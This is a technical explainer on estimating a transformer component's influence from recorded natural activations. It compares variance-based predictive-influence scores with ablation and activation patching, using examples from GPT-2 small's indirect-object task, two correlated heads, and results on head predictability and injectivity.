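# Estimating a Neural Network Component's Influence from Natural Activations, Without Interventions

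## Components, activations and two ways of asking what matters

Natural activations are the values that a neural network's internal components take when the network runs on ordinary inputs and nobody changes anything inside it. One way to estimate a component's influence is to measure how much its natural activations improve predictions of what the network does. This improvement is the component's predictive influence, and it is treated as evidence of how much the component matters.

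The question of which components matter belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of how a network computes its behaviour. Researchers usually answer this question by intervention. They overwrite what a component produces, run the rest of the network, and measure how much the network's output changes. Predictive influence needs no overwriting, which makes it attractive but also causes most of the doubts about it.

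### The transformer as a graph of components

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use to test methods, the vector has 768 numbers. This vector is the initial value of a running total at each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to that total, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

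The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, describes each of these parts as "reading" its input from the stream, by a linear projection, and "writing" its result back by addition. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, Barez and colleagues put it like this:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

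The stream at the end is therefore the original token vectors plus everything that the heads and MLPs have added along the way. (The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step, which for a fixed input mostly amounts to reweighting the contributions.)

An attention head carries information between token positions. At each position, it computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, uses the weights to average vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities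 for the next token.

The network is therefore a graph whose nodes are components. An edge runs from one component to another wherever the output of the first can reach the input of the second. Because everything passes through one shared stream, a head in layer 2 has an edge to every head and MLP in the layers above it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. A circuit is a subgraph, meaning a subset of the components and connections, that researchers claim carries out a particular task.

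Caching an activation means saving a copy of a component's output during a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to logits. Saving the copy does not affect the run. For an attention head, the saved value is normally the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at one position, so a 14-token prompt yields 14 vectors per head, and the analyst has to decide which to use. The final position is a common choice because the prediction comes from there. A neuron gives a single number at each position, as does a learned feature, which is a direction that an auxiliary model such as a sparse autoencoder has extracted from the activations. Analysts can also save a head's attention weights, but these show which positions the head draws on rather than what it adds.

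### A behaviour measure

Asking whether a component matters requires a number that stands for what the network does. The best-known example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". The task goes by the name of indirect object identification, or IOI, and the behaviour measure is the logit difference:

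$$Y = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$$

A positive value means the network gives "Mary" the higher probability. Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the right name was more probable than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

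The difference is more useful than the logit of "Mary" alone. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* points out that the parts of the network that merely favour a name at this point in the sentence should raise both logits equally, so their effects cancel. Some irrelevant influences remain after the subtraction. "John" is the more common token, and Nanda puts the network's built-in bias towards it over "Mary" at about 1, a third of a typical logit difference. That bias lowers $Y$ when the answer is Mary and raises it when the answer is John, so some of the variation in $Y$ from prompt to prompt has nothing to do with working out who received the drink.

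### Activations as random variables

A trained network is deterministic: the same prompt always produces the same activations and the same logits. (Chatbots vary their answers because the software draws the next token at random after the network has computed its logits.) Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the network accordingly as a causal model with a single source of randomness, the input. Draw a prompt $X$ from some distribution, and the activation of component $c$ and the behaviour measure both become random variables:

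$$A_c = g_c(X), \qquad Y = F(X)$$

Here the network's weights fix the functions $g_c$ and $F$. Any statistical relation between $A_c$ and $Y$ exists because both depend on the same prompt.

If two prompts give a head nearly the same activation but have different logit differences, the prompts differ in some way that this head's output does not reflect, and other components have passed that difference on to the network's output. The scatter around any prediction of $Y$ from $A_c$ therefore comes from the rest of the network, not from measurement noise.

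The choice of prompts also affects which influences can be detected from natural activations. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. In every sentence, the next word should be a name. Suppose a head signals that a name is due by adding the same vector each time. The network may depend heavily on this head, but the head's activation never varies over these prompts, so it cannot help predict anything. The only remedy is a wider set of prompts, including some where the next word should not be a name.

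### Changing an activation

An intervention replaces the natural value $A_c(x)$ on a prompt $x$ with some other value $\tilde a$, after which the later components compute their outputs afresh. The effect is the change in the behaviour measure:

$$s_c(x) = Y(x) - Y(x;\ A_c \leftarrow \tilde a)$$

Methods differ mainly in where $\tilde a$ comes from. Ablation uses a value meant to carry no information about the prompt. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, list the usual options:

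- zero ablation, which sets the activation to a vector of zeros;
- mean ablation, which uses the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts;
- resample ablation, which uses the activation from one other prompt, drawn at random from such a set.

They also mention noise interventions, which take the value from a run on a randomly perturbed input.

Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead of the IOI sentences. Every IOI sentence repeats one name, so averaging over them would have preserved the fact that there is a duplicate, which is a clue to the answer. A study of natural variation on the IOI prompts alone also can't detect the influence of anything constant across them, including the presence of a duplicate.

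Activation patching takes $\tilde a$ from a second prompt that the researcher has matched to the first. In Nanda's example the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", with the answer Mary. The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave the bag to" at the end, which makes the answer John. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) sets out the procedure as three forward passes: one on each prompt, and a third in which the researcher swaps in a component's activation from the other run. If the third run uses the corrupted prompt with one clean activation, the result shows how much of the clean answer that activation brings back. Asiaee writes this as a fraction:

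$$\frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the clean prompt gives a logit difference of 3, the corrupted prompt −3, and the patched run 0. The patch has recovered half of the behaviour. Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run to see what it disrupts. Nanda compares this to ablation and regards patching a clean activation into the corrupted run as stronger evidence, because a single activation is then enough to restore the answer.

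Attribution patching estimates the same effect without performing the overwrite. It multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the behaviour measure, that is, by the rate at which $Y$ would change if the activation moved slightly:

$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass (the computation that yields gradients) give the estimate for every component at once. The formula treats the network as linear near the corrupted run. According to Nanda, this approximation works acceptably for small pieces, such as the output of one head, but badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

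### Recording activations instead

The observational approach does not use $\tilde a$. The researcher runs the network on $n$ prompts, saves the pair $(A_c, Y)$ for each, and measures how strongly the two are associated. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines a quantity as observational if it depends only on the joint distribution of activations and outputs. Correlations, differences between class averages and the coefficients of a fitted regression all meet this definition.

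An intervention changes one component while the prompt stays the same, whereas in recorded data all the components change together as the prompt changes. In the notation of causal inference, recorded data give $E[Y \mid A_c = a]$, the average behaviour over prompts where the component happens to output $a$. An intervention gives $E[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(A_c = a)]$, the average behaviour when the component is forced to output $a$ on every prompt. These averages can differ. For example, if longer prompts raise a head's output and also lower the logit difference through other heads, then the head's output predicts the logit difference even if overwriting that output would not change it.

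Studies built on interventions also use recorded activations. Wang and colleagues used patching to find a few heads in the late layers. Then, over 500 samples, they plotted each head's attention to a name against how strongly the head wrote in the direction of that name's logit. The correlation was above 0.81, which supported their view that these heads copy names. This plot relates two properties of the same head, whereas a predictive-influence score relates the head to the output of the whole network, using recorded values where Wang and colleagues used patching.

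### Reasons given for not intervening

The case for leaving the network alone rests on several claims about interventions, and each of them is open to test.

One difference between intervening on components and recording their activations is the compute required. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that an exhaustive search needs a number of forward passes proportional to the number of components. With 1,000 prompts, that is 144,000 altered runs for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and about 37 million for its roughly 37,000 neurons. Recording takes only 1,000 runs for either, because a single pass exposes every component. This comparison applies only to exact patching. Attribution patching, which approximates patching, needs far less compute. Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1,200 heads, it takes about 30,000 times less compute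 on a 100-token prompt than patching every head at every position. Recording also needs many prompts to give a result, while patching needs only one pair.

Another worry is that the result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. Wang and colleagues call zero "an arbitrary value" because later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a constant offset, and zero ablation gave them noisy results. Other replacements are arbitrary in their own ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) argues that a patching score depends on both the clean prompt and the source of the replacement, so it is not a fixed property of a component. For whole circuits, *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods. A natural-variation score needs no replacement value, but it is still partly arbitrary because it depends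 on the choice of prompts. That choice can decide the result, as the head that always signals a name shows.

Another objection is that interventions put the network into states it never reaches on its own. Ferrando and colleagues discuss this as a problem of "ecological validity", mainly for zero and noise interventions. The objection applies less to resampling, because the replacement is a value the component does produce. But that value is then combined with activations from a different prompt, and the combination may never occur naturally. Ferrando and colleagues add that later components sometimes compensate for the change, which obscures the original component's role.

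Patching also requires matched pairs of prompts, and Ferrando and colleagues list the effort of designing them as a drawback of circuit analysis. For many behaviours, there is no obvious corrupted prompt to pair with the original. Recording activations requires only a set of prompts and a measure of the behaviour that applies to all of them.

### Gradients and decompositions

Two other families of methods also leave the forward pass untouched, and it is easy to confuse them with the study of natural variation.

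A gradient measures how the output would respond to a very small change in an activation at one input. Mueller and colleagues do not count gradient methods as causal, because these methods never establish what happens when the activation takes another value, but they accept a gradient's magnitude as a local approximation of a component's impact. Computing a gradient requires differentiating through the network's internal functions, and recorded pairs of activation and behaviour do not contain those functions. Guo and colleagues stress that natural prompts reveal the network's response only along the variation those prompts produce, whereas a gradient covers every direction, including those in which no prompt moves the activation.

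Decomposition methods split a single forward pass into contributions. Since the final residual stream is a sum, and the unembedding is linear, each component's vector has its own direct share in the logits. For a head that writes the vector $v_c(x)$ at the final position, the direct share in the logit difference is

$$v_c(x) \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

where $u$ is the unembedding vector of each name. Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit difference attribution. The sum omits any effect that a head has by way of later components. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which ranks heads by contrasts in such shares, does not assume that they add up to the true effect of an intervention, because the final normalisation and the interactions downstream can be nonlinear. Information flow routes, a related technique, trace contributions through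 the whole network in one pass.

Both families can score a component from a single prompt, whereas a natural-variation score needs several because it depends on variation between prompts. For example, in a task whose two possible answers are always "yes" and "no", a head might add the same push towards "yes" on every prompt. Decomposition assigns that head a large contribution each time, and a gradient may show that the output is sensitive to it. But because the push never varies, the head's predictive influence over those prompts is zero.

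## What a predictive-influence score measures

A component whose output never varies has a predictive influence of zero. To define the score for other components independently of any estimation method, suppose for now that a researcher knows the joint distribution of the activation $A_c$ and the behaviour measure $Y$ exactly, as if they had recorded the network on every prompt the prompt distribution can produce.

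### Marginal influence

Someone who knows nothing about a prompt minimises their squared error by guessing the average logit difference. The expected squared error of that guess is the variance of $Y$. Someone who knows the head's activation can instead guess the average over the prompts that share this activation, $E[Y \mid A_c]$. Their expected error is $E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid A_c)]$, and the law of total variance relates the two:

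$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid A_c]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid A_c)]$$

Marginal influence is the first term on the right as a share of the whole:

$$M_c = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid A_c])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The marginal influence $M_c$ lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0.9 means that knowing the head's output removes 90% of the squared error in predicting $Y$. This is the $R^2$ of regression, except that the predictor can take any form. If $A_c$ is a single number and its relation to $Y$ is linear, $M_c$ equals the squared correlation. If $Y = A_c^2$ and $A_c$ is symmetric around zero, the correlation is 0 but $M_c$ is 1.

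The same ratio is the first-order Sobol index of sensitivity analysis, a field that studies how variation in a system's inputs contributes to variation in its output. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, also use the variance of the conditional expectation, to score a network's input features. They separate what a variable adds from what it passes on. In their relay-race example, runner B hands over late, but part of that delay came from runner A, so B's intrinsic contribution is only the part that B added. Marginal influence does not separate the two, so a head that copies an earlier head's output scores as high as the earlier head.

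But the intrinsic measure doesn't carry over to components inside a network. Saha and colleagues give each input feature its own independent source of randomness and define the feature's intrinsic contribution by what that source explains. Once the prompt is fixed, a head has no randomness left, so every component would get an intrinsic contribution of zero and the prompt would get the entire contribution.

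### Mutual information

Marginal influence measures only changes in the average of $Y$. Suppose a head outputs 0 on half of the prompts and 1 on the other half. The logit difference is always 0 when the head outputs 0, and is +3 or −3 equally often when it outputs 1. The average is zero in both cases, so $M_c = 0$, even though the head's output distinguishes prompts on which the two names have equal logits from prompts on which one name's logit is much higher.

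Mutual information covers such cases because it compares whole distributions:

$$I(A_c; Y) = E\left[\log \frac{p(A_c, Y)}{p(A_c)\,p(Y)}\right]$$

Mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent. In the example it is one bit, because the head produces one of two equally likely values, and which one can be determined exactly from the logit difference.

Mutual information also stays the same if the researcher applies any one-to-one function to the behaviour measure, but marginal influence may change. In the indirect object task, the right name is already far more probable than the wrong one at the average logit difference, so further increases barely change the probability. A head that mostly affects how far the logit difference rises above this level could score high on marginal influence if $Y$ is the logit difference and low if $Y$ is the probability.

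Mutual information has a less convenient scale than $M_c$. It has no upper limit for continuous variables, and it is infinite when a continuous $Y$ is an exact function of the activation. If $A_c$ and $Y$ are jointly Gaussian, either measure can be calculated from the other using $I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - M_c)$.

### Conditional influence

Conditional influence is what a component adds to a prediction that already uses other components. Let $S$ be a named set of these others and $A_S$ their activations. Then

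$$C_{c \mid S} = \frac{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid A_S)] - E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid A_S, A_c)]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The numerator is the rise in unexplained variance when the researcher drops $c$ from the predictors. If $S$ is empty, the formula reduces to marginal influence.

Statisticians have several estimators for this quantity, some of which look quite different from one another. Leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, compares the error of a predictor fitted with the variable to the error of one fitted without it. Conditional permutation importance fits only the full predictor. It then replaces the variable with a fresh draw from the values it takes when the other variables stay as they are, and measures how much the error grows. (The draw has to respect the other variables because shuffling values freely produces impossible cases. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* gives the example of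 a positive pregnancy value landing in a man's medical record.)

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, prove that both methods have the same target under squared error. Write $\mu$ for the best prediction from all the variables, $E[Y \mid A_S, A_c]$. Leaving out $c$ replaces $\mu$ with its average given $A_S$, and the error grows by the mean squared gap between the two:

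$$E[\mathrm{Var}(\mu \mid A_S)]$$

Permutation compares two independent copies of $\mu$ that share the same $A_S$. The squared difference between two independent copies is on average twice the variance, so the permutation measure includes a factor of one half and gives the same number. Dividing this number by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ gives $C_{c \mid S}$.

A component's conditional influence depends on $S$, so it has no single value. Each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small has $2^{143}$ (about $10^{43}$) possible sets of other heads. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a weighted average of the head's influence over all these sets. Du and colleagues note that nobody can compute it exactly for more than a very small number of variables, so in practice researchers sample from the sets.

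### Two correlated heads

A small example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose two heads each output a single number, $A$ and $B$, and the logit difference is their sum, $Y = A + B$. Over the chosen prompts, $A$ and $B$ are each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8.

The variance of the sum is $1 + 1 + 2(0.8) = 3.6$. When the first head outputs $a$, the second head outputs $0.8a$ on average, so $E[Y \mid A = a] = 1.8a$. The variance of this prediction is $1.8^2 = 3.24$, so the first head's marginal influence is $3.24 / 3.6 = 0.9$. By symmetry, the second head also scores 0.9.

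To compute the conditional influence, suppose $B$ is already known. Only $A$ is left to predict, and its variance given $B$ is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. Adding $A$ to the predictors removes all of that variance, so the conditional influence is $0.36 / 3.6 = 0.1$, again the same for each head.

With a general correlation $\rho$, the formulas are

$$M = \frac{1+\rho}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Marginal influence of each head | Conditional influence of each head | Mutual information with $Y$ (bits) |
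|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.66 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 3.82 |

As the correlation approaches 1, each head alone predicts the logit difference almost perfectly, and neither improves the prediction once the other is known. Both heads would therefore rank at the top by marginal influence and at the bottom by conditional influence. Only the prompts differ between rows of the table, and the network adds the two numbers in every row.

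When the correlation is negative, the order reverses. The two outputs tend to cancel, so neither predicts the sum well alone, but each improves the prediction once the other is known.

At $\rho = 0.8$, the two heads together explain all of the variance, but their marginal scores add up to 1.8 because each includes the part the heads share. Their conditional scores add up to 0.2 because both exclude that part. Scoring the heads in sequence gives a total of 1, with a marginal influence of 0.9 for the first head and a conditional influence of 0.1 for the second, but the larger share goes to whichever head is scored first. The Shapley value averages over the two orders and gives each head 0.5. A researcher who suspects that two heads perform the same function can also score them together as one component.

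### Removing the correlation first

Du and colleagues call the fall in conditional influence "correlation distortion", a problem Verdinelli and Wasserman had raised earlier. LOCO and conditional permutation importance share this problem because they have the same target, and the Shapley value can have it too because it averages LOCO scores. In the extreme case, two variables that are exact copies of each other both score zero, whatever weight the function gives them.

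In their second example, $X_1 = X_2^2$, $X_2$ is symmetric around zero, and $Y$ depends only on $X_1$. Since $X_2$ determines $X_1$, adding $X_1$ to $X_2$ doesn't improve the prediction of $Y$. Adding $X_2$ to $X_1$ doesn't help either, because it supplies only the sign of $X_2$, which has no bearing on $Y$. Both variables therefore score zero, even though each alone predicts $Y$ as well as possible.

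"Bias" may be too strong a word for this. Du and colleagues accept that LOCO is the right tool for selecting features, where a duplicate is useless. The score is misleading when read as the strength of the relation between a variable and the outcome. The same holds for network components. A low conditional influence is good evidence that a head's output is predictable from the others, at least in the parts relevant to $Y$, but poor evidence that the network doesn't use the head.

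Their own method, disentangled feature importance, first converts the correlated variables into independent ones. It has three stages. A transport map turns the variables $X$ into new variables $Z$ with independent coordinates while moving the values as little as possible, measured by squared distance. (In the general version the map is partly random, and a tuning parameter sets how much.) Each new coordinate then gets the usual leave-one-out score:

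$$\phi_{Z_j} = E[\mathrm{Var}(\eta(Z) \mid Z_{-j})], \qquad \eta(Z) = E[Y \mid Z]$$

Here $Z_{-j}$ stands for all the coordinates except $Z_j$. With independent coordinates there is no overlap to distort the score. In the last stage, the method hands these scores back to the original variables according to how strongly each variable moves with each new coordinate:

$$\phi_{X_l} = \sum_j E\left[\mathrm{Var}(\eta(Z) \mid Z_{-j}) \left(\frac{\partial S_l(Z)}{\partial z_j}\right)^2\right], \qquad S_l(z) = E[X_l \mid Z = z]$$

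For Gaussian variables the map is linear, $Z = \Sigma^{-1/2} X$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. In the two-head example, each new coordinate has a score of 1.8. Mapping these scores back to the heads gives each head $0.8 \times 1.8 + 0.2 \times 1.8 = 1.8$, which is half of the total variance of 3.6. Each head's share is one half for every correlation below 1. For linear models with Gaussian inputs, the method reproduces the division of $R^2$ that Genizi published in 1993.

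The result still depends on the map. For two variables that are exact copies of each other, Du and colleagues choose one new coordinate equal to the shared value and a second that is pure noise. This map gives each variable the whole variance, whereas the symmetric Gaussian map gives each half. They acknowledge that their method is a family of measures, which the analyst narrows to one by fixing the cost of moving values, the reference distribution and the amount of randomness.

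Du and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with 2,000 samples, using random forests as predictors. In one model, the outcome was $5X_1$ plus noise, and a second variable, $X_2$, did not affect the outcome but had a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$. The LOCO score of $X_1$ was well below its value at a correlation of 0.2. Disentangled importance gave $X_1$ at least 16 of the 25 units of predictable variance, but it also gave $X_2$ a positive score. The Gaussian formula implies 17 units for $X_1$ and 8 for $X_2$. Du and colleagues count the positive score for $X_2$ as a success because $X_2$ does carry information about the outcome. Someone looking for the heads that a network uses would probably call it a false positive. Marginal influence has the same problem to a greater degree, since $X_2$ alone explains 64% of the predictable variance.

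A score based only on marginal association cannot distinguish the used variable, $X_1$, from its unused correlate, $X_2$. Conditional influence can here, because $X_2$ adds nothing once $X_1$ is known, but its score for $X_1$ also shrinks towards zero as the correlation rises. Du and colleagues tested their method on simulations and an HIV-1 dataset, not on activations. Their method also treats every variable as a single number, while a head's output is a vector with hundreds of entries.

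### How often heads predict one another

This matters in practice because measurements suggest that the components of real networks are far from independent. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how well one head's internal vectors can be reconstructed from those of other heads in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These vectors are queries and keys, which a head compares to obtain its attention weights, and values, which it averages using those weights.

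For the main analysis, the researchers ran three of the models on 150 passages of web text, about 30,000 tokens in total. For every ordered pair of heads, they fitted a linear regression to predict the target head's activations from those of another head in the same or an earlier layer. For keys in Llama-3.1 8B, the median $R^2$ was 0.57, and three quarters of the pairs exceeded 0.5. With the five best predictors for each head, the mean $R^2$ rose to 0.76. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it was often above 0.85.

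Training produces this overlap. In a randomly initialised copy of Llama, the average $R^2$ between two heads was below 0.05. Across the training checkpoints released for OLMo-2, the overlap within layers grew steadily.

These figures don't translate directly into conditional influence. Heads overlapped most in their keys, but a predictive-influence score usually uses the vector a head adds to the residual stream. That vector depends most directly on the values, whose subspaces stayed nearly orthogonal between heads throughout training. An $R^2$ of 0.76 also leaves 24% of the variance unexplained, and that 24% could contain the information relevant to a given behaviour.

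In one experiment, the researchers reconstructed half of the heads' vectors from the other half while Llama was running, to save memory. Average accuracy on a group of mathematics benchmarks fell from 36.8% to 34.8% when they reconstructed only keys, to 32.5% with only values, and to 30.0% with both. So the part of the vectors that other heads could not supply affected accuracy, more for values than for keys.

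The web passages in the main analysis are also far more varied than the prompts in most circuit studies. When prompts come from a few templates, they differ in fewer ways, so more heads are likely to vary together. The higher $R^2$ on mathematics problems fits this, although nobody has measured $R^2$ on the standard circuit tasks.

### The saturation problem

Heads can be correlated to varying degrees. The network's determinism creates a second difficulty, which affects even a single component considered alone.

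The behaviour measure $Y$ is a function of the prompt, so if no two prompts give a component the same activation, that activation determines $Y$. Then $E[Y \mid A_c] = Y$, and the component's marginal influence is exactly 1, even if the rest of the network ignores it. If the activations of the named set $S$ also identify the prompt, every other component has a conditional influence of 0. When every component's activation identifies the prompt, all marginal influences are 1 and all conditional influences are 0, so neither measure can rank the components.

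*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) gives reason to think that this is the normal situation. It proves that a transformer language model is almost surely injective, meaning that it maps different prompts to different hidden states. The hidden state here is the final residual stream vector at the last token.

The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues treats the squared distance between two different prompts' hidden states as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because every operation in the network, from softmax to layer normalisation, is real-analytic. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. The distance is not zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts. Passing the embeddings through unchanged is enough if the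 prompts differ at the last token, and if they first differ earlier, one head can attend to the point of difference. The distance is therefore zero only on a set of measure zero, and randomly initialised weights fall outside that set, separating the prompts, with probability one. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that a gradient step cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume, so any finite amount of training preserves the property.

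They also searched for exceptions. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, they found no two with the same last-token state in any model or layer they tested. They counted two states as identical if the distance between them was below 0.000001. The closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1 8B was 0.62 apart, while the closest pair in the first layer was only 0.001 apart.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no identical last-token states in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, either at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers.

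The theorem covers only the residual stream. A similar argument may well apply to the output of a single head, since the output at the last position depends on all the earlier tokens, but Nikolaou and colleagues do not prove it. A head's output could be injective despite its small dimension, because a single real number can distinguish any finite set of prompts. Some components are clearly not injective. A sparse autoencoder feature is exactly zero on most prompts, and a ReLU neuron is exactly zero whenever its input is negative. The marginal influence of these components can stay below 1 even with an unlimited predictor.

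### Information that a predictor can use

Saturation describes the information that exists in principle, which may be more than anyone can extract. Work on recovering prompts from hidden states illustrates this gap.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt one token at a time, trying candidates until the hidden state matches. It recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 small in an average of 28 seconds. A version that tried candidates in random order took over an hour.

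Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on 10-token prompts and the last-layer states of the same model. They recovered 35% of the prompts exactly with a small search and 66.9% with a larger one. Doubling the number of search steps and checking 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000 raised this to 97.5%. The hidden states carried the same information each time, and only the search effort differed. Both methods also had far more to work with than a researcher who fits a predictor to recorded pairs, because they used the hidden state at every position and could run the network to check each guess.

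This suggests a more useful definition, in which the predictor has to come from a limited class of functions $\mathcal{F}$:

$$M_c^{\mathcal{F}} = 1 - \frac{\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} E\left[(Y - f(A_c))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The predictive-influence score equals the marginal influence when all functions are allowed, and the ordinary $R^2$ when only linear functions are. A class of smooth functions gives a score in between, because a smooth function has to make similar predictions for similar activations.

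Suppose two heads each give every prompt a different output, so that the output identifies the prompt. The first outputs a number close to the logit difference, plus a tiny amount unique to each prompt. The second gives each prompt an arbitrary number, like a serial number. Both have a marginal influence of 1, but a smooth predictor scores close to 1 on the first head and close to 0 on the second. The restricted score therefore measures whether prompts with similar activations also have similar behaviour. This is a more reasonable measure of influence than the mere presence of information. A high score is still not evidence that later layers use how the activations are arranged, which is a question about necessity.

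A limited sample has much the same effect. If the researcher fits the predictor on 1,000 prompts and tests it on others, the serial numbers don't help, because every test prompt has a new one. How quickly a score approaches its limit as prompts are added depends on the estimator.

A third option is to reduce the activation, either by keeping only a few directions of the vector, such as the one that separates the logits of the two names, or by sorting the values into ten bins. Keeping one direction is not enough by itself, since one exact number may still identify the prompt. Sorting limits the information if the bins are coarse, but the experiments with 8-bit and 4-bit rounding show that a vector with thousands of coordinates remains almost unique even when each coordinate can take very few values.

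The researcher makes all three choices, and they can change a ranking even when the network stays the same. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* gives an example from ordinary data analysis. It fits four kinds of model to the same housing data and scores the features in each with the same method. Three of the models fitted well, but the scores still differed meaningfully from model to model. Anyone reporting a predictive-influence score should therefore describe the predictor, the number of prompts and any reduction of the activation.

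The score should also come with a description of the prompts. In the two-head example, a different set of prompts could lower the correlation between the heads from 0.8 to 0, which would raise each head's conditional influence from 0.1 to 0.5 with no change to the network. Without any of these limits, every component that identifies the prompt would get the same score, so any difference in score between such components depends at least partly on the limits.

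### Variance shares under intervention

A researcher can also measure shares of variance by changing activations. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, do this with a method they call Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition. They patch in one component's output from a donor prompt, record how far the logit difference moves, repeat this over many pairs of prompts and compute

$$ST_{\text{swap}} = \frac{E[(Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

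A second index, $ST_{\text{zero}}$, uses zero ablation instead. The denominator is the same as in predictive influence, apart from the factor of 2, but the numerator comes from altered runs of the network. The difference between the indices, $\delta = ST_{\text{swap}} - ST_{\text{zero}}$, is positive if the wrong content does more damage than no content.

On factual recall in GPT-2 small, the first MLP's swap index was 2.31 times its zero index. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", replacing this MLP's output with its output from an unrelated prompt moved the correct answer, "Yahoo", from first place to 95th. The swap index ranked this MLP first of 24 components, each either an MLP or all the attention heads in one layer. Zero ablation ranked it ninth, and direct logit attribution ranked it eleventh. On the indirect object task, the difference between the swap and zero indices was negative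 for the same MLP, and attention in layers 9 and 10 had the largest positive differences. Like predictive influence, these indices describe a component on a particular task.

In the two-head example, the swap index depends entirely on where the replacement for $A$ comes from:

| Source of the replacement for $A$ | Index at $\rho = 0.8$ | Index as $\rho$ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any prompt | 0.28 | 0.25 |
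| A prompt with the same $B$ | 0.10 | 0 |
| A prompt with the same $Y$ | 0.03 | 0 |

The second row is exactly the conditional influence, by the equivalence that Du and colleagues prove. The equivalence holds here because the true function is a plain sum, so the best predictor from recorded data agrees with the network. The first row has no counterpart in recorded data. It stays well above zero however strongly the heads correlate, because it pairs values of $A$ and $B$ that rarely or never occur together.

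Guo and colleagues' method comes closest to the third row. They choose each donor from the ten prompts most similar to the original in logit difference and in the total direct contribution of each layer, so that the swapped activation stays close to what the network normally produces. If the match on $Y$ were exact, a head that predicts $Y$ well would receive nearly the same activation it already had, so its index would be small. The actual matches are looser, and they report that their main rankings stayed stable when they varied the number of candidate donors or picked donors at random.

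Natural variation and intervention would agree if the components were independent. The ideal version of the index assumes independence, and in the two-head example it gives each head 0.5, the same as both kinds of predictive influence at $\rho = 0$. Guo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference between the measured index and the ideal one. The bound grows with a term for the dependence between components, which better donor matching does not reduce. The proof requires this term to be at most half the variance that $Y$ would have if the components were independent. In the two-head example, that variance is 2 and the dependence term is $2\rho$, so the proof does not apply when the correlation exceeds 0.5.

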